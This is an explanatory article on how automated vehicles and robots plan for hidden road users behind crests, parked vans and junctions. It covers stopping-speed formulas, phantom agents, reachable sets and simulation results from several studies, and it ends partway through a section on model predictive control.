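# How autonomous systems plan for agents and hazards they cannot see

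## Why a car must plan for road users it cannot see

Automated vehicles detect other road users with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. All three need a clear line of sight, which a hill, a bend, a building or a parked van can block. Engineers call this an occlusion. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) note in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* that occlusions are common in everyday driving, and that driverless cars have collided with vehicles and a cyclist hidden behind a bus or truck.

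In the simplest case, a car is nearing the crest of a hill and its sensors detect nothing on the far side. Because the hill blocks their view, they would detect nothing whether the road was empty or there was a broken-down car a few metres past the top. Detecting nothing is evidence of an empty road only in places where the sensors would have detected an object if one were there. The software therefore needs to record where the car could see as well as what it saw.

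Researchers call a problem like this partially observable because the right action depends on facts that the sensors do not supply. The car making the decision is called the ego vehicle, and its field of view is the region in which its sensors would detect any road user present. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models this region as every point within sensor range that a straight line from the car can reach without passing through an object. The region shifts as the ego vehicle and other traffic move. Zhang and Fisac, like Nyberg and colleagues, assume that the car detects everything inside the region correctly. Real sensors do not always do so, and Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the field of view by a small margin to allow for errors.

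A hidden agent is a road user or other actor that may exist outside the field of view. The hidden set contains every state such an agent could be in, given what the car has observed so far. A state includes speed as well as position, because a stopped car behind the crest calls for different precautions than a car doing 20 m/s at the same spot. Unlike a hidden set, a belief also represents how likely each possibility is, as a probability distribution over the states that the system cannot observe directly.

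The last term, the planning horizon, is how far into the future each plan extends. In a crest example from Nyberg and colleagues, the horizon is 5 seconds and the planner computes a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

### The stopping-speed formula

Traffic law has long had a rule that covers crests. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* tells British drivers to go at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Germany's traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), contain much the same rule. A little algebra converts the rule into a maximum speed for a given sight distance.

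Suppose the car travels at speed v, the road is visibly clear for a distance d, the brakes take effect after a reaction time t, and the car then slows at a constant rate a. During the reaction time it covers vt. Braking to a standstill takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The highest safe speed is the one at which the two distances together use up all the visible road:

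vt + v²/(2a) = d

Multiplying by 2a gives the quadratic v² + 2atv − 2ad = 0, and its positive solution is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) derives the same expression as a speed limit that a car could recompute continuously as it drives. The expression assumes a constant speed during the reaction time.

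In the hill example from Nyberg and colleagues, the car can see 15 m of road from the top. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and one planning cycle of 0.2 s passes before braking starts. The highest speed from which it can stop within those 15 m is about 11.3 m/s (41 km/h). At that speed, it travels a little over 2 m before the brakes act and nearly 13 m while braking.

The target speed on that road is 15 m/s (54 km/h). At that speed, a car travels 3 m before its brakes act and another 22.5 m while braking at 5 m/s², so it needs 25.5 m to stop but can see only 15 m ahead. If a stationary car comes into view at that distance, 12 m remain for braking. The square of the speed falls from 225 to 105 (225 − 2 × 5 × 12), so the moving car hits the stationary one at about 10.2 m/s (37 km/h). If it approached at 13 m/s, it would still hit at about 6.7 m/s. At 11.25 m/s, a quarter below the target speed,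 it would stop in time.

The car also needs to start slowing early enough. Further back, it can see 50 m, for which the formula allows more than 21 m/s, so its speed of 15 m/s is within the limit. The view then shortens as the car climbs. Slowing from 15 m/s to 11.3 m/s takes about 10 m at full braking and about 24 m at a gentler 2 m/s². A planner that checks its speed only against the currently visible road will tend to brake late and hard, which is one reason to plan several seconds ahead.

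The calculated safe speed also depends on the assumed reaction time and braking rate. Graubohm and colleagues use a reaction time of 1 s, which covers detecting and classifying the object and then getting the brakes to respond. This lowers the safe speed for the same 15 m of road from 11.3 m/s to about 8.2 m/s. They add that a car may brake at less than 1 m/s² on winter roads. At 1 m/s², with the same 1 s reaction time, the safe speed is about 4.6 m/s (16 km/h).

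### Hidden agents that move

The formula protects against an obstacle that stays where it first appears. It also protects against a hidden car driving away from the ego vehicle, since that car leaves more room than a parked one. It fails when the obstacle moves in other ways.

On a narrow road, a car must plan for oncoming traffic it cannot yet see. Two drivers who can each stop within 15 m need 30 m between them, but at a blind crest they may first see each other when they are 15 m apart. Where a road is so narrow that oncoming vehicles could be endangered, German regulations require drivers to be able to stop within half the distance they can see. For the car at the crest, that means stopping within 7.5 m, which limits its speed to about 7.7 m/s. The rule works if both drivers follow it, but an oncoming car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s², and it would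 hit the ego vehicle even if the ego vehicle had already stopped.

A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van is harder to plan for, because the distance that matters is the distance to the corner of the van, which shrinks towards zero as the car approaches. Graubohm and colleagues check first whether a person behind the van could reach the car's path before the front of the car has passed and, if so, whether the car could stop short of that point. The situation is dangerous when the car is far enough away for the person to get in front of it but too close to stop.

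Suppose the car passes 1 m from the van. A pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed that Graubohm and colleagues use, covers that metre in about 0.6 s. With the same braking and 0.2 s reaction time as in the crest example, the dangerous gap disappears only if the car is travelling below about 4 m/s. A child running at 10 km/h covers the metre in about 0.36 s, which lowers the safe speed to about 1.6 m/s. If the car takes a full second to react, either pedestrian reaches its path before it starts braking, so no steady speed is safe and the car has to creep until its sensors can see round the van. When Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing a large recreational vehicle at this distance, the calculated speed limit fell below 1 m/s for a short stretch. Even then some contact remains possible, because a pedestrian can run into the side of a stationary car.

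Being able to stop may not help when the ego vehicle must cross the hidden agent's path. A car pulling out of a side road from rest might have to cover 10 m to clear the crossing traffic. At 4 m/s² this takes about 2.2 s, and a car on the main road at 15 m/s travels about 34 m in that time. The driver therefore needs to see about 34 m along the main road, however short the car's own stopping distance is. Braking halfway would leave the car standing in the other vehicle's way. For this reason, Zhang and Fisac do not count a car as safe when it has stopped in a junction or an oncoming lane, and they call it a weak guarantee to ensure only that the ego vehicle is stationary when a collision happens.

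A fallback is a manoeuvre that the car keeps available in case a hidden road user appears. It needs a safe place to end as well as enough road to stop in. To judge whether a place is safe, the planner needs some description of who might be out of sight and how they might move.

### Three ways to represent the unseen

One approach is to invent a specific road user, called a phantom agent, and plan as if it were real. The stopping-speed formula already contains one, a stationary car placed exactly where the view ends. Graubohm and colleagues put another behind the parked van by treating any gap large enough to hide a person as if it held someone about to cross. The method takes little computation and is easy to inspect, because anyone can see which agent the car slowed down for. Its protection depends on the choice of phantom. For example, at a crest on a narrow road, a planner that assumes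 only a stationary car has not allowed for an oncoming one.

A planner can account for every possible hidden agent instead of choosing one. It starts with every state a hidden agent could be in now and applies every movement that the agent's speed and acceleration limits permit. The result is a reachable set, which contains all the states the agent could be in at a given later time. Computing this set exactly is often impractical, so planners use an over-approximation, a set that contains every true possibility and perhaps some impossible ones. If the ego vehicle's path stays clear of this set, no agent that respects the assumed limits can hit it. However, the sets grow quickly. A hidden car that may be doing anything from 0 to 20 m/s could be anywhere along a 20 m stretch after one second and a 100 m stretch after five. Zhang and Fisac object that avoiding the whole set ignores the ego vehicle's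 future ability to see the other vehicle when it emerges and respond to what it does.

Neither method takes account of how likely a hidden agent is. A blind driveway on an empty lane and a gap between vans outside a school can produce the same hidden set. Probabilistic planners estimate the chance that a hidden patch of road is occupied, or maintain a full belief about who is there and how fast they are moving, and weigh possible collisions against delay. The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the system chooses actions based on its belief and updates that belief with each new observation. Zhang and Fisac write that POMDP planners drive less conservatively but offer no safety guarantees and need a simplified model of the world to be computable. Nyberg and colleagues add that the fast solvers sample possible futures and handle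 rare events badly. This is a problem here because a child running out is a rare event. The estimates also need data. Graubohm and colleagues write that, to quantify the remaining risk, a developer would have to know how often people step out from hidden places in the area where the car operates.

### Safety and progress

Caution adds a few seconds at the crest, but it can add much more on a street lined with parked vehicles. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three parked recreational vehicles with 0.325 m to spare, on a road with a 30 km/h limit. With no allowance for hidden pedestrians, the trip took 16.8 s. Under their moderate assumptions (a walking pedestrian, a one-second reaction and braking at 6.5 m/s²), it took 29.1 s, and the car slowed to less than walking pace at each vehicle. Under extremely pessimistic assumptions, with slow reactions, black ice and pedestrians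 sprinting out, it took 76 s. Even the moderate assumptions made the ride extremely uncomfortable and would probably have held up traffic unacceptably, and the car could still have hit a child who ran.

The street they chose was a hard case, as they say. With more room to the side, the car could have avoided most of the slowing, and a roof sensor might have seen over the bonnets of lower parked vehicles. But narrow streets with tall parked vehicles are fairly common, and human drivers do not usually crawl along them.

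Lawmakers want cars to drive safely without needlessly holding up traffic. The section of the German regulations from the Bundesministerium der Justiz that requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see also forbids them to drive so slowly, without good reason, that they obstruct traffic. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which call for the absence of unreasonable risk and for performance at least equal to a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft also had a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under guidance the United Kingdom proposed in April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), waiting at an unprotected turn, for instance, would not breach that requirement merely because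 other road users had to adjust their speed.

None of this determines how fast a car should pass a parked van. According to Graubohm and colleagues, the European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated vehicles require "risk minimising behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians but don't describe it further. In practice, the developer chooses an assumed pedestrian speed, a reaction time and a braking rate, and every car in the fleet uses them.

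## Phantom agents at the edge of sight

The pedestrian behind the parked van is one phantom agent, but a real street may have dozens of places where someone could be hidden, so the software needs a routine for deciding where to put phantoms and how to respond to them. In *Overcoming Blind Spots*, Moller, Trauth and Betz (2024) released such a routine as an open-source module called FRENETIX-Occlusion. It attaches to a planner that generates many candidate trajectories and ranks them with a cost function, and it rejects those that would be too dangerous if the phantoms were real.

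### From blind spot to braking

The first step is to work out which parts of the road the sensors can see, often by ray casting. The software draws straight lines outwards from the sensor and ends each one at the first object it meets or at the limit of the sensor's range. Joining the ends gives the outline of the visible area, and the rest of the road is occluded. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for lidar, with a neural network first detecting the objects that block the rays. The rays need to be close together, because at one degree apart the gap between neighbouring rays is nearly 0.9 m at 50 m, and a child could stand in it. FRENETIX-Occlusion instead takes the outline of the area within sensor range and subtracts the areas behind buildings and other road users. It repeats this at every time step and assumes that the sensors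 see nothing beyond the edge of the road.

The module then looks for places where a phantom could start and skips any hidden area too small to hold one. Behind a parked vehicle, it follows lines at right angles to the car's planned path and puts a pedestrian where the lines pass from visible to hidden ground. At a bend, it puts a pedestrian where the planned path goes out of sight. Behind a moving vehicle, it puts a cyclist or another vehicle at the centre of the hidden area.

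Each phantom moves at a constant speed. Pedestrians walk straight across the road. Cyclists and vehicles stay in their lanes and keep to permitted speeds, and where a lane divides, the module predicts a separate trajectory for each possible turn.

The module uses these predictions to score every candidate trajectory with criticality measures, which are numerical estimates of how dangerous an encounter would be. Several are times or distances, such as the time before a collision or the gap at the closest approach. The brake threat number is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the car's maximum deceleration, so a value of 0.2 means that a fifth of its braking capacity would be enough. Harm is the estimated probability of severe injury given the speed and angle of impact, and is higher for people not protected by a vehicle. Risk is harm multiplied by the probability of the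 collision.

Developers set a limit for each measure they use. If a trajectory exceeds any limit, the planner discards it and tries the next best one. Near a blind spot, the remaining trajectories tend to be slower, so the car brakes before anyone has appeared.

Moller and colleagues tested the module in four simulated scenarios. In one, the car turned left while another car blocked its view of a cyclist. Without limits, the planner braked only when the cyclist came into view, and the car hit the cyclist. With a limit on risk, the planner slowed the car earlier and avoided the collision. It also slowed the car when there was no cyclist, as any method that plans for phantom agents must.

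The results depended heavily on the limits. On a street with parked vehicles, the planner without limits never slowed below 4.9 m/s and had a collision. A brake threat limit of 0.3 lowered the minimum speed to 3.0 m/s, which was still too fast to avoid the collision, while a limit of 0.2 lowered it to 1.6 m/s and prevented the collision. With a harm limit of 0.2, the minimum speed was 3.8 m/s and the car still collided. A harm limit of 0.1 lowered the minimum to 0.74 m/s and prevented the collision, so the minimum speeds under the two successful limits differed by about a factor of two.

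Stricter limits sometimes led to a higher minimum speed. In the left-turn scenario, the car slowed to 3.1 m/s with a brake threat limit of 0.1 and to 2.2 m/s with the looser limit of 0.2, perhaps because the stricter limit made it brake earlier, so it needed to brake less once the cyclist appeared. These are single runs, so they show how the module behaves but don't give a collision rate. Moller and colleagues acknowledge that no set of limits suits every traffic situation.

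### The speed limit beside parked cars

When a car passes parked vehicles, a formula can replace the scoring of trajectories. Graubohm and colleagues put a phantom pedestrian at the point nearest the lane where a parked vehicle could hide a whole person. Let g be the distance from that point to the strip of road the car will cover, u the pedestrian's speed, s the distance from the front of the car to the possible collision point, and v the car's speed. The pedestrian can get in front of the car if

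g/u ≤ s/v

Only while this condition holds, the stopping-speed formula used for the hill crest sets the car's speed limit, with s in place of the visible distance.

With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6.5 m/s², the car can travel at no more than 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) at 20 m from the collision point, 6.6 m/s at 10 m, 3.9 m/s at 5 m and 0.9 m/s at 1 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h must start slowing about 29 m away.

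How far the limit falls before it lapses depends on the gap and the walking speed. While the pedestrian crosses the gap, a car at a steady speed travels vg/u. To stop, it needs vt + v²/(2a), where t is the reaction time and a the braking rate. If the first distance is at least as long as the second, the car can always either stop in time or get past. Setting the two equal and dividing by v gives the highest steady speed at which this is true:

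v = 2a(g/u − t)

The table below uses the same reaction time and braking rate. The first column of speeds is for a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h, the speed of the child dummy in a test by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. The last column is for a running child.

| Distance the pedestrian must cover | Pedestrian at 5 km/h | Pedestrian at 5.8 km/h (1.6 m/s) | Pedestrian at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
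| 1 m | no safe steady speed | no safe steady speed | no safe steady speed |
| 2 m | 21 km/h | 12 km/h | no safe steady speed |
| 3 m | 54 km/h | 41 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 4 m | 88 km/h | 70 km/h | 21 km/h |

At the walking speed that Graubohm and colleagues use, each extra metre of gap between the car and the parked cars lets it drive about 29 km/h faster, so steering further away can avoid most of the braking. If the assumed pedestrian speed doubles, the car needs twice the gap to keep the same speed. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, assumed a pedestrian who moves as fast as a human physically can. It found that a car would have to drive below 1 m/s even when passing 5 m from the parked vehicles, and called this too defensive.

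Where the table shows no safe steady speed, the car can still get past, because its view improves as it approaches. To stay completely hidden, a person of width w must stand further back as the sensor sees further round the corner. For a sensor level with the front of the car, Graubohm and colleagues calculate the distance the pedestrian must cover as

g = L + w(L + y)/s

where L is the gap between the car and the parked vehicle, and y is how far the sensor sits from the side of the car nearest the parked vehicle. Take a gap of 1 m, a sensor on the far front corner of a car 2.1 m wide, and a child 0.25 m across. When the car is 10 m away, the child has to cover 1.08 m. When it is 1 m away, the child has to cover nearly 1.8 m, which takes 1.1 s at 1.6 m/s. By then a car creeping at 1 m/s has passed. A sensor on the roof or behind the windscreen looks round the corner later, so the car would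 have to slow down even more at small gaps.

A module in Autoware, open-source software for automated driving, uses the same comparison of arrival times. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Occlusion Spot*, developers set the phantom's speed and radius, the largest sideways distance to consider and a minimum speed for the car. The module can leave out people behind guard rails, fences and walls, and the Foundation considers it unreasonable to plan for someone jumping out from behind a moving vehicle. The module also limits braking so that the car does not slow too much. These choices make the ride smoother, but each leaves some possible pedestrians unprotected. The Foundation describes the module as a prototype.

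### Spreading a phantom along a lane

A hidden car in a side road is harder to place because it could be anywhere along the lane and travelling at almost any speed. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called simplified reachability quantification, which spreads the phantom car's possible positions over the whole hidden stretch.

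Their software finds the points where the centre line of each lane leaves the visible area. If the ego vehicle could reach such a point within the prediction horizon, the software puts a stationary phantom at the first one on the route. For other lanes that lead into the route, it follows the hidden lane backwards until the road is visible again or a vehicle starting there could no longer reach the route in time. It assumes that a vehicle is somewhere on this stretch and moves at a constant speed. Every position on the stretch is treated as equally likely, as is every speed from zero to a chosen maximum.

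The next step is to calculate how much of this range of possibilities threatens each point on the road. From a starting position x, a vehicle reaches a point y within the horizon T if its speed is between (y − x)/T and the maximum V. The width of that band is V − (y − x)/T, and adding up the bands over all starting positions gives a score for the point. If the hidden stretch has length L and even a vehicle at its far end could reach the point in time, the score for a point beyond the stretch is

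L × [V − (d₁ + d₂)/(2T)]

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the point to the two ends of the stretch. For example, suppose the hidden stretch is 20 m long and ends at a corner, the maximum speed is 15 m/s and the horizon is 3 s. Of all the combinations of position and speed, 78% reach the corner in time, 56% reach a point 10 m past it and 12.5% reach a point 30 m past it. A method that keeps clear of the whole reachable set treats all three points alike.

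Park and colleagues then multiply the score by the length of the stretch, because a longer stretch is more likely to contain a vehicle. They add up the results along the route and convert the total into a speed limit that falls linearly as the total rises. The total is not a probability of collision, so developers have to tune the conversion. The limit has a minimum, which keeps the car from stopping permanently in front of a blind area.

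The experiments used five scenarios, each with a hidden agent and each run 500 times in the CARLA driving simulator. Hidden pedestrians moved at 4–6 km/h, and vehicles moved at 1 to 1.5 times the speed limit. The comparison methods were a planner that did not account for occlusions and one that avoided every area a hidden agent could reach.

| Scenario | No occlusion awareness: collisions, time | Simplified reachability: collisions, time | Avoiding the whole reachable set: collisions, time, runs in which the car froze |
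|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (with a turn) | 15.8%, 14.2 s | 6.0%, 20.6 s | 0%, 31.5 s, 70% |
| 2 (with a turn) | 0.6%, 15.0 s | 0.2%, 16.8 s | 0%, 27.3 s, 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6%, 8.8 s | 1.4%, 13.0 s | 0%, 21.6 s, 0% |
| 4 | 1.2%, 11.1 s | 0.4%, 17.4 s | 0%, 27.6 s, 0% |
| 5 (hidden pedestrians) | 24.0%, 12.6 s | 10.0%, 13.8 s | 0%, 30.3 s, 97.8% |

In their summary, Park and colleagues report that crossing an intersection took 1.48 times as long with occlusion awareness as without it, while collisions fell by a factor of up to 6.14 and discomfort, a measure of hard braking and acceleration, by a factor of up to 5.03. The 1.48 and 6.14 figures both match scenario 3. Across the five scenarios, crossing took about 10% to 57% longer, and collisions fell by a factor of 2.4 to 6.1.

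In scenario 5, one run in ten still ended in a crash. The collision rates apply when someone is hidden and about to emerge, so the rate per blind corner on ordinary roads would be much lower. The car would be delayed at empty corners too, however. Avoiding the whole reachable set prevented every collision, but the car almost never got through scenario 5.

Later planners have reused the idea. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use phantom vehicles to set speed bounds for a planner that computes its intended trajectory and a fallback together. They tested the planner in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale robot vehicle.

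### What a few phantoms leave out

A vehicle whose trajectory avoids every phantom may still hit a hidden agent that no phantom represents. Moller and colleagues timed their module with an average of two phantoms. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026), Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri sampled the blind areas in eight recorded traffic scenes and found an average of 3,000 to 3,700 places per scene where a vehicle or pedestrian could be hidden, depending on how much of the past they considered. At many of these places, the hidden agent could have been moving at any of several speeds.

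Small differences in where a planner places a phantom can matter. FRENETIX-Occlusion puts its phantom cyclist at the centre of the hidden area behind a moving vehicle. If that area is 10 m long, a real cyclist could be 5 m closer to the junction than the phantom and, at 5 m/s, would arrive a second earlier. A car at 8 m/s covers 8 m in that second.

A planner that assumes only the fastest possible phantom can miss a collision with a slower one. Suppose the ego vehicle will reach a crossing point in 3 s and a hidden car is 20 m from the same point. At 15 m/s, the hidden car clears the point in less than 2 s and the planner finds no conflict, but at 6.7 m/s the two cars arrive together. Assuming a constant speed also leaves out a driver who accelerates or brakes partway.

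Tan and colleagues search for the hidden trajectory that is worst after the ego vehicle has responded, because the ego vehicle may be able to easily avoid a phantom that would hit it on its planned path. Their software generates hidden vehicles that obey traffic rules and would hit the ego vehicle if it kept to its current plan. It finds the best available response to each and selects the hidden vehicle for which that response scores lowest on progress and comfort. It then repeats the search against the new plan.

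In six of the eight scenes, Tan and colleagues found a hidden vehicle that would have hit the ego vehicle if it had followed its original plan. The ego vehicle could avoid all six, and its score fell from 100 to between 85 and 96. They found no such vehicle in the other two scenes, but warn that this doesn't prove there was none, because the search tried only a finite number of trajectories. The same limit applies to any method that tests a list of phantoms, however long. A guarantee requires a set that covers every movement the hidden agent could make.

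Other researchers have tried to make the phantoms more realistic. Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz (2025), in *From Shadows to Safety*, gave them more varied behaviour and combined them with tracking of the hidden areas over time. Some planners also assign each phantom a probability that it exists. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, instead trained a network to predict where hidden traffic is dangerous. Recordings contain few dangerous encounters with hidden traffic, so they generated artificial ones in which a hidden vehicle pursues the ego vehicle while staying close to realistic driving. Their planner kept longer times to collision than an earlier learned method, but it produces a map of risk scores rather than specific hidden drivers that an engineer could examine.

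One argument for phantom agents is transparency. Graubohm and colleagues argue that an explicit speed rule makes a car's treatment of blind spots traceable and lets others evaluate it separately from the rest of the software. After a crash, an investigator could find that the car had allowed for a hidden pedestrian moving at 1.6 m/s, but the child was running twice as fast. People outside the company could also dispute the assumed speed before the car went on sale.

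Phantoms can also take little time to compute. Park and colleagues' method took 1.3 to 2.7 ms per calculation, compared with 19 to 40 ms for one that sampled up to 40,000 possible hidden vehicles. The time saved depends on how much detail the planner needs. On a laptop, FRENETIX-Occlusion typically predicted its pedestrians in about 0.4 ms, but vehicles took about 110 ms because the module had to work out their routes. Calculating the brake threat number took about 16 ms more per trajectory, so checking twenty trajectories one after another would take about 0.3 s.

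A planner sometimes needs to check only one phantom. If a parked van blocks the view, the hidden pedestrian who starts closest to the lane and moves at the highest assumed speed reaches the car's path first. If the car can always either stop for that pedestrian or pass before they arrive, it can do the same for anyone who starts further back or walks more slowly, provided they cross directly and the assumptions about braking and reaction time hold. At a junction, one phantom may not cover all the others, because a slower car can cause a collision where a faster one would not.

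## Reachable sets that cover every hidden movement

At a junction, a planner that tests phantoms one by one has to try many combinations of position and speed. A reachable set covers all of them at once. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, define it in essentially this way:

R(t) = { χ(t; s₀, u) : s₀ ∈ S₀, with the state in S and u in U at every moment up to t }

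Here S₀ contains every state the agent could be in now, which for a hidden agent is the hidden set. One possible history of accelerating, braking and steering is written u, and χ is the state the agent would be in at time t if it started from s₀ and followed u. S and U set the limits, such as a top speed and a maximum acceleration. R(t) therefore contains every state the agent could be in at time t, given some permitted start and some permitted movement.

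### How the sets grow

Along a single lane, the agent's possible positions form an interval. Suppose the sensors have measured a car at v₀ = 10 m/s, which can accelerate or brake at a = 8 m/s² and has a top speed of 15 m/s. It travels farthest by accelerating, covering v₀t + ½at² until it reaches top speed, and least by braking, covering v₀t − ½at² until it stops. After 1 s it is between 6 m and 13.4 m from where it started, and after 2 s between 6.3 m and 28.4 m.

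For a hidden car, the starting point and speed are unknown too. If the hidden stretch of lane has length L and ends at a corner, the rearmost possibility is a car standing at the far end. The foremost is a car already at the corner and travelling at its top speed V. Measured from the corner, the interval is

[−L, Vt]

The acceleration limit has no effect on the front of this interval, because the car may already be travelling at V.

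A pedestrian can walk in any direction, so within time t, a pedestrian with top speed v can reach any point in a disc of radius vt around the starting point. The disc's area is πv²t², so doubling the planning horizon t quadruples the area.

| Horizon | Hidden car, up to 15 m/s: reach past the corner | Pedestrian, up to 2 m/s: radius of disc | Area of disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 2 m | 13 m² |
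| 2 s | 30 m | 4 m | 50 m² |
| 4 s | 60 m | 8 m | 201 m² |

A hidden pedestrian could usually start from more than one point. If they could emerge anywhere along a straight line of length L, the set of points they could reach within time t at speeds up to v is a capsule, a rectangle with a semicircle at each end. Its area is 2Lvt + πv²t². For a 3 m line and a top speed of 2 m/s, the area is about 25 m² after 1 s and 74 m² after 2 s. Doubling the horizon therefore triples the area in this case, and the ratio approaches four for longer horizons.

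### Why a set that is too large gives a guarantee

Let T be the ground that hidden agents could occupy at some moment, O an over-approximation of it, and E the ground that the ego vehicle would cover. If T lies inside O, and E does not overlap O, then E cannot overlap T. The planner therefore doesn't have to determine which of the possibilities is true. If E does overlap O, the danger may be real or may come from impossible states that the approximation includes. These false alarms can delay the vehicle but do not cause collisions.

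Koschi and Althoff make the sets smaller by intersecting them. If several over-approximations each contain every true possibility, their overlap does too. A planner can compute one set from the physics of acceleration and another from the shape of the lane, and keep only the overlap. Each set also has to cover a whole interval of time. A car at 20 m/s moves 5 m in a quarter of a second, so a planner that compared positions only every quarter of a second could miss a collision in between.

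The guarantee holds only if the sensors detect every agent inside the field of view and agents keep to the assumed speed and acceleration limits. If the planner has used traffic rules to remove possibilities, agents must also obey those rules. In *OcclusionCBF*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) prove that their robot avoids hidden obstacles, but the proof applies only to movements that the predicted sets cover.

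### Checking a trajectory at a blind junction

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, applied the method to junctions. Their software finds each place where the border of the field of view crosses a lane, and keeps those through which a vehicle with right of way could enter the ego vehicle's path. At each one it places a single virtual vehicle that may be anywhere along the border segment, at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit, and heading up to 22.5° off the direction of the lane. Vehicles hidden further back need no separate treatment, because they must cross the border first and cannot get ahead of one that starts there at full speed.

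Every 0.1 s, the planner builds a trial trajectory that combines the intended movement for the next 0.1 s with braking to a safe state afterwards. If the whole trajectory stays clear of every reachable set, the car carries out the intended movement. If not, the planner shifts the intended acceleration towards braking and tries again. If no trial trajectory stays clear, the car follows the braking manoeuvre that the planner verified in the previous cycle, so a car that starts with a verified manoeuvre always has one.

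The more gently the car brakes, the further ahead the planner must predict. From 9 m/s, the speed used in the tests, stopping at 4 m/s² takes 2.25 s. A hidden car at 15.4 m/s (110% of a 14 m/s limit) covers about 35 m in that time. Braking at 2 m/s² would double both figures, and the planner would find conflicts at many more junctions. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 m/s² as a compromise between keeping emergency braking comfortable and avoiding excessive caution the rest of the time.

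The simulations covered three junctions, with perfect perception and a sensor range of 50 m. In one, the ego vehicle had to merge at a T-junction where a container hid the main road until about 2 m before the merge. Without reachable sets for hidden vehicles, the ego vehicle kept its speed for 2.1 s, saw the other vehicle and braked too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With the sets, it slowed early and stopped to give way. If the road had been empty, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

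At another junction, a passing vehicle blocked the car's view of a lane that its sensors had partly observed a moment earlier. The car slowed more than necessary because its software did not use the earlier observation. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest tracking hidden areas over time to avoid this. In all three scenarios, the car also resorted to emergency braking when no hidden vehicle was there, which they attribute to their simple planner.

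### Trimming the sets with traffic rules

Reachable sets are very large when only physical limits constrain them. A car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction could be up to 16 m to either side of its straight-ahead path after 2 s. If the planner assumes that the car stays in its lane, the region shrinks from 32 m wide to the width of the lane.

Koschi and Althoff do this systematically for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Some of their limits come from physics, such as maximum acceleration, engine power and turning radius. The rest come from international traffic law. By default, they assume that vehicles travel at no more than 1.2 times the speed limit and do not reverse, leave the road, turn across traffic that has priority or overtake on the wrong side. They also assume that drivers behind the ego vehicle keep a safe distance. Without that assumption, the reachable set of any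 car close behind would soon cover the ego vehicle, and no trajectory would pass the check.

Koschi and Althoff call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident. It may still be in one, since another driver can hit it from behind. They argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than no guarantee, and they say most probabilistic methods provide none.

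In March 2019 they ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives along a 17 km route near Munich. The software predicted 163,715 detected and 211,863 phantom road users over 29,818 planning steps. They did not yet have approval to let the software drive, so they computed trajectories afterwards from the recordings. They found collision-free trajectories in all but a few situations. In one of these, the software had no information about who had priority, so the predicted set for an oncoming car covered the BMW's lane.

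The drives provide little evidence about hazards hidden behind parked vans, however, because the software assumed a rectangular field of view, 100 m by 60 m, with no occlusions inside it. It placed the phantoms at the edge of this rectangle. Koschi and Althoff tested occlusion by other traffic in a simulated junction, where the software created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 static obstacles.

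The recordings also show how often real road users went beyond the assumed limits:

| Assumption | Default limit | How often the software had to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's top speed | 2 m/s | 5.8% |
| Pedestrian's acceleration | 1 m/s² | 6.9% |
| Vehicle's speed relative to the speed limit | 1.2 times | 0.2% |
| Vehicle stays on its permitted lanes | – | 2.3% |
| Cyclist stays on permitted lanes | – | 31% |

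Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to noisy measurements or gaps in the map rather than misbehaviour. But some violations were real, and pedestrians do run. When the software had to raise its limit on pedestrian speed, the measured speed averaged about 2.9 m/s. Someone moving at that speed covers nearly 9 m over the 3 s horizon and ends up well outside the 6 m disc.

As soon as CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the published version of the tool, detects that a road user has violated an assumption, it drops that assumption for that road user, which enlarges their reachable set. It can't do this for a hidden agent, because it can't detect that the agent is speeding until the agent comes into view. The default limits therefore matter most for agents the car can't see.

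### Why every plan ends in a stop

Traffic rules are little help to a robot in a warehouse or a car in an unmapped yard. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that hidden agents have a known top speed and may move in any direction. The method builds on model predictive control, in which a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then replans from new measurements.

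The robot finds occlusions by comparing neighbouring lidar readings. If one ray stops at 2 m and the next at 6 m, there is a corner between them, and the line of sight past it marks the edge of a hidden area. The planner treats that line as the starting set and grows a capsule around it that is wider at each later step of the plan. At each step, the robot must stay clear of that step's capsule. The last two positions in the plan must also be identical, so that the robot ends the plan stopped.

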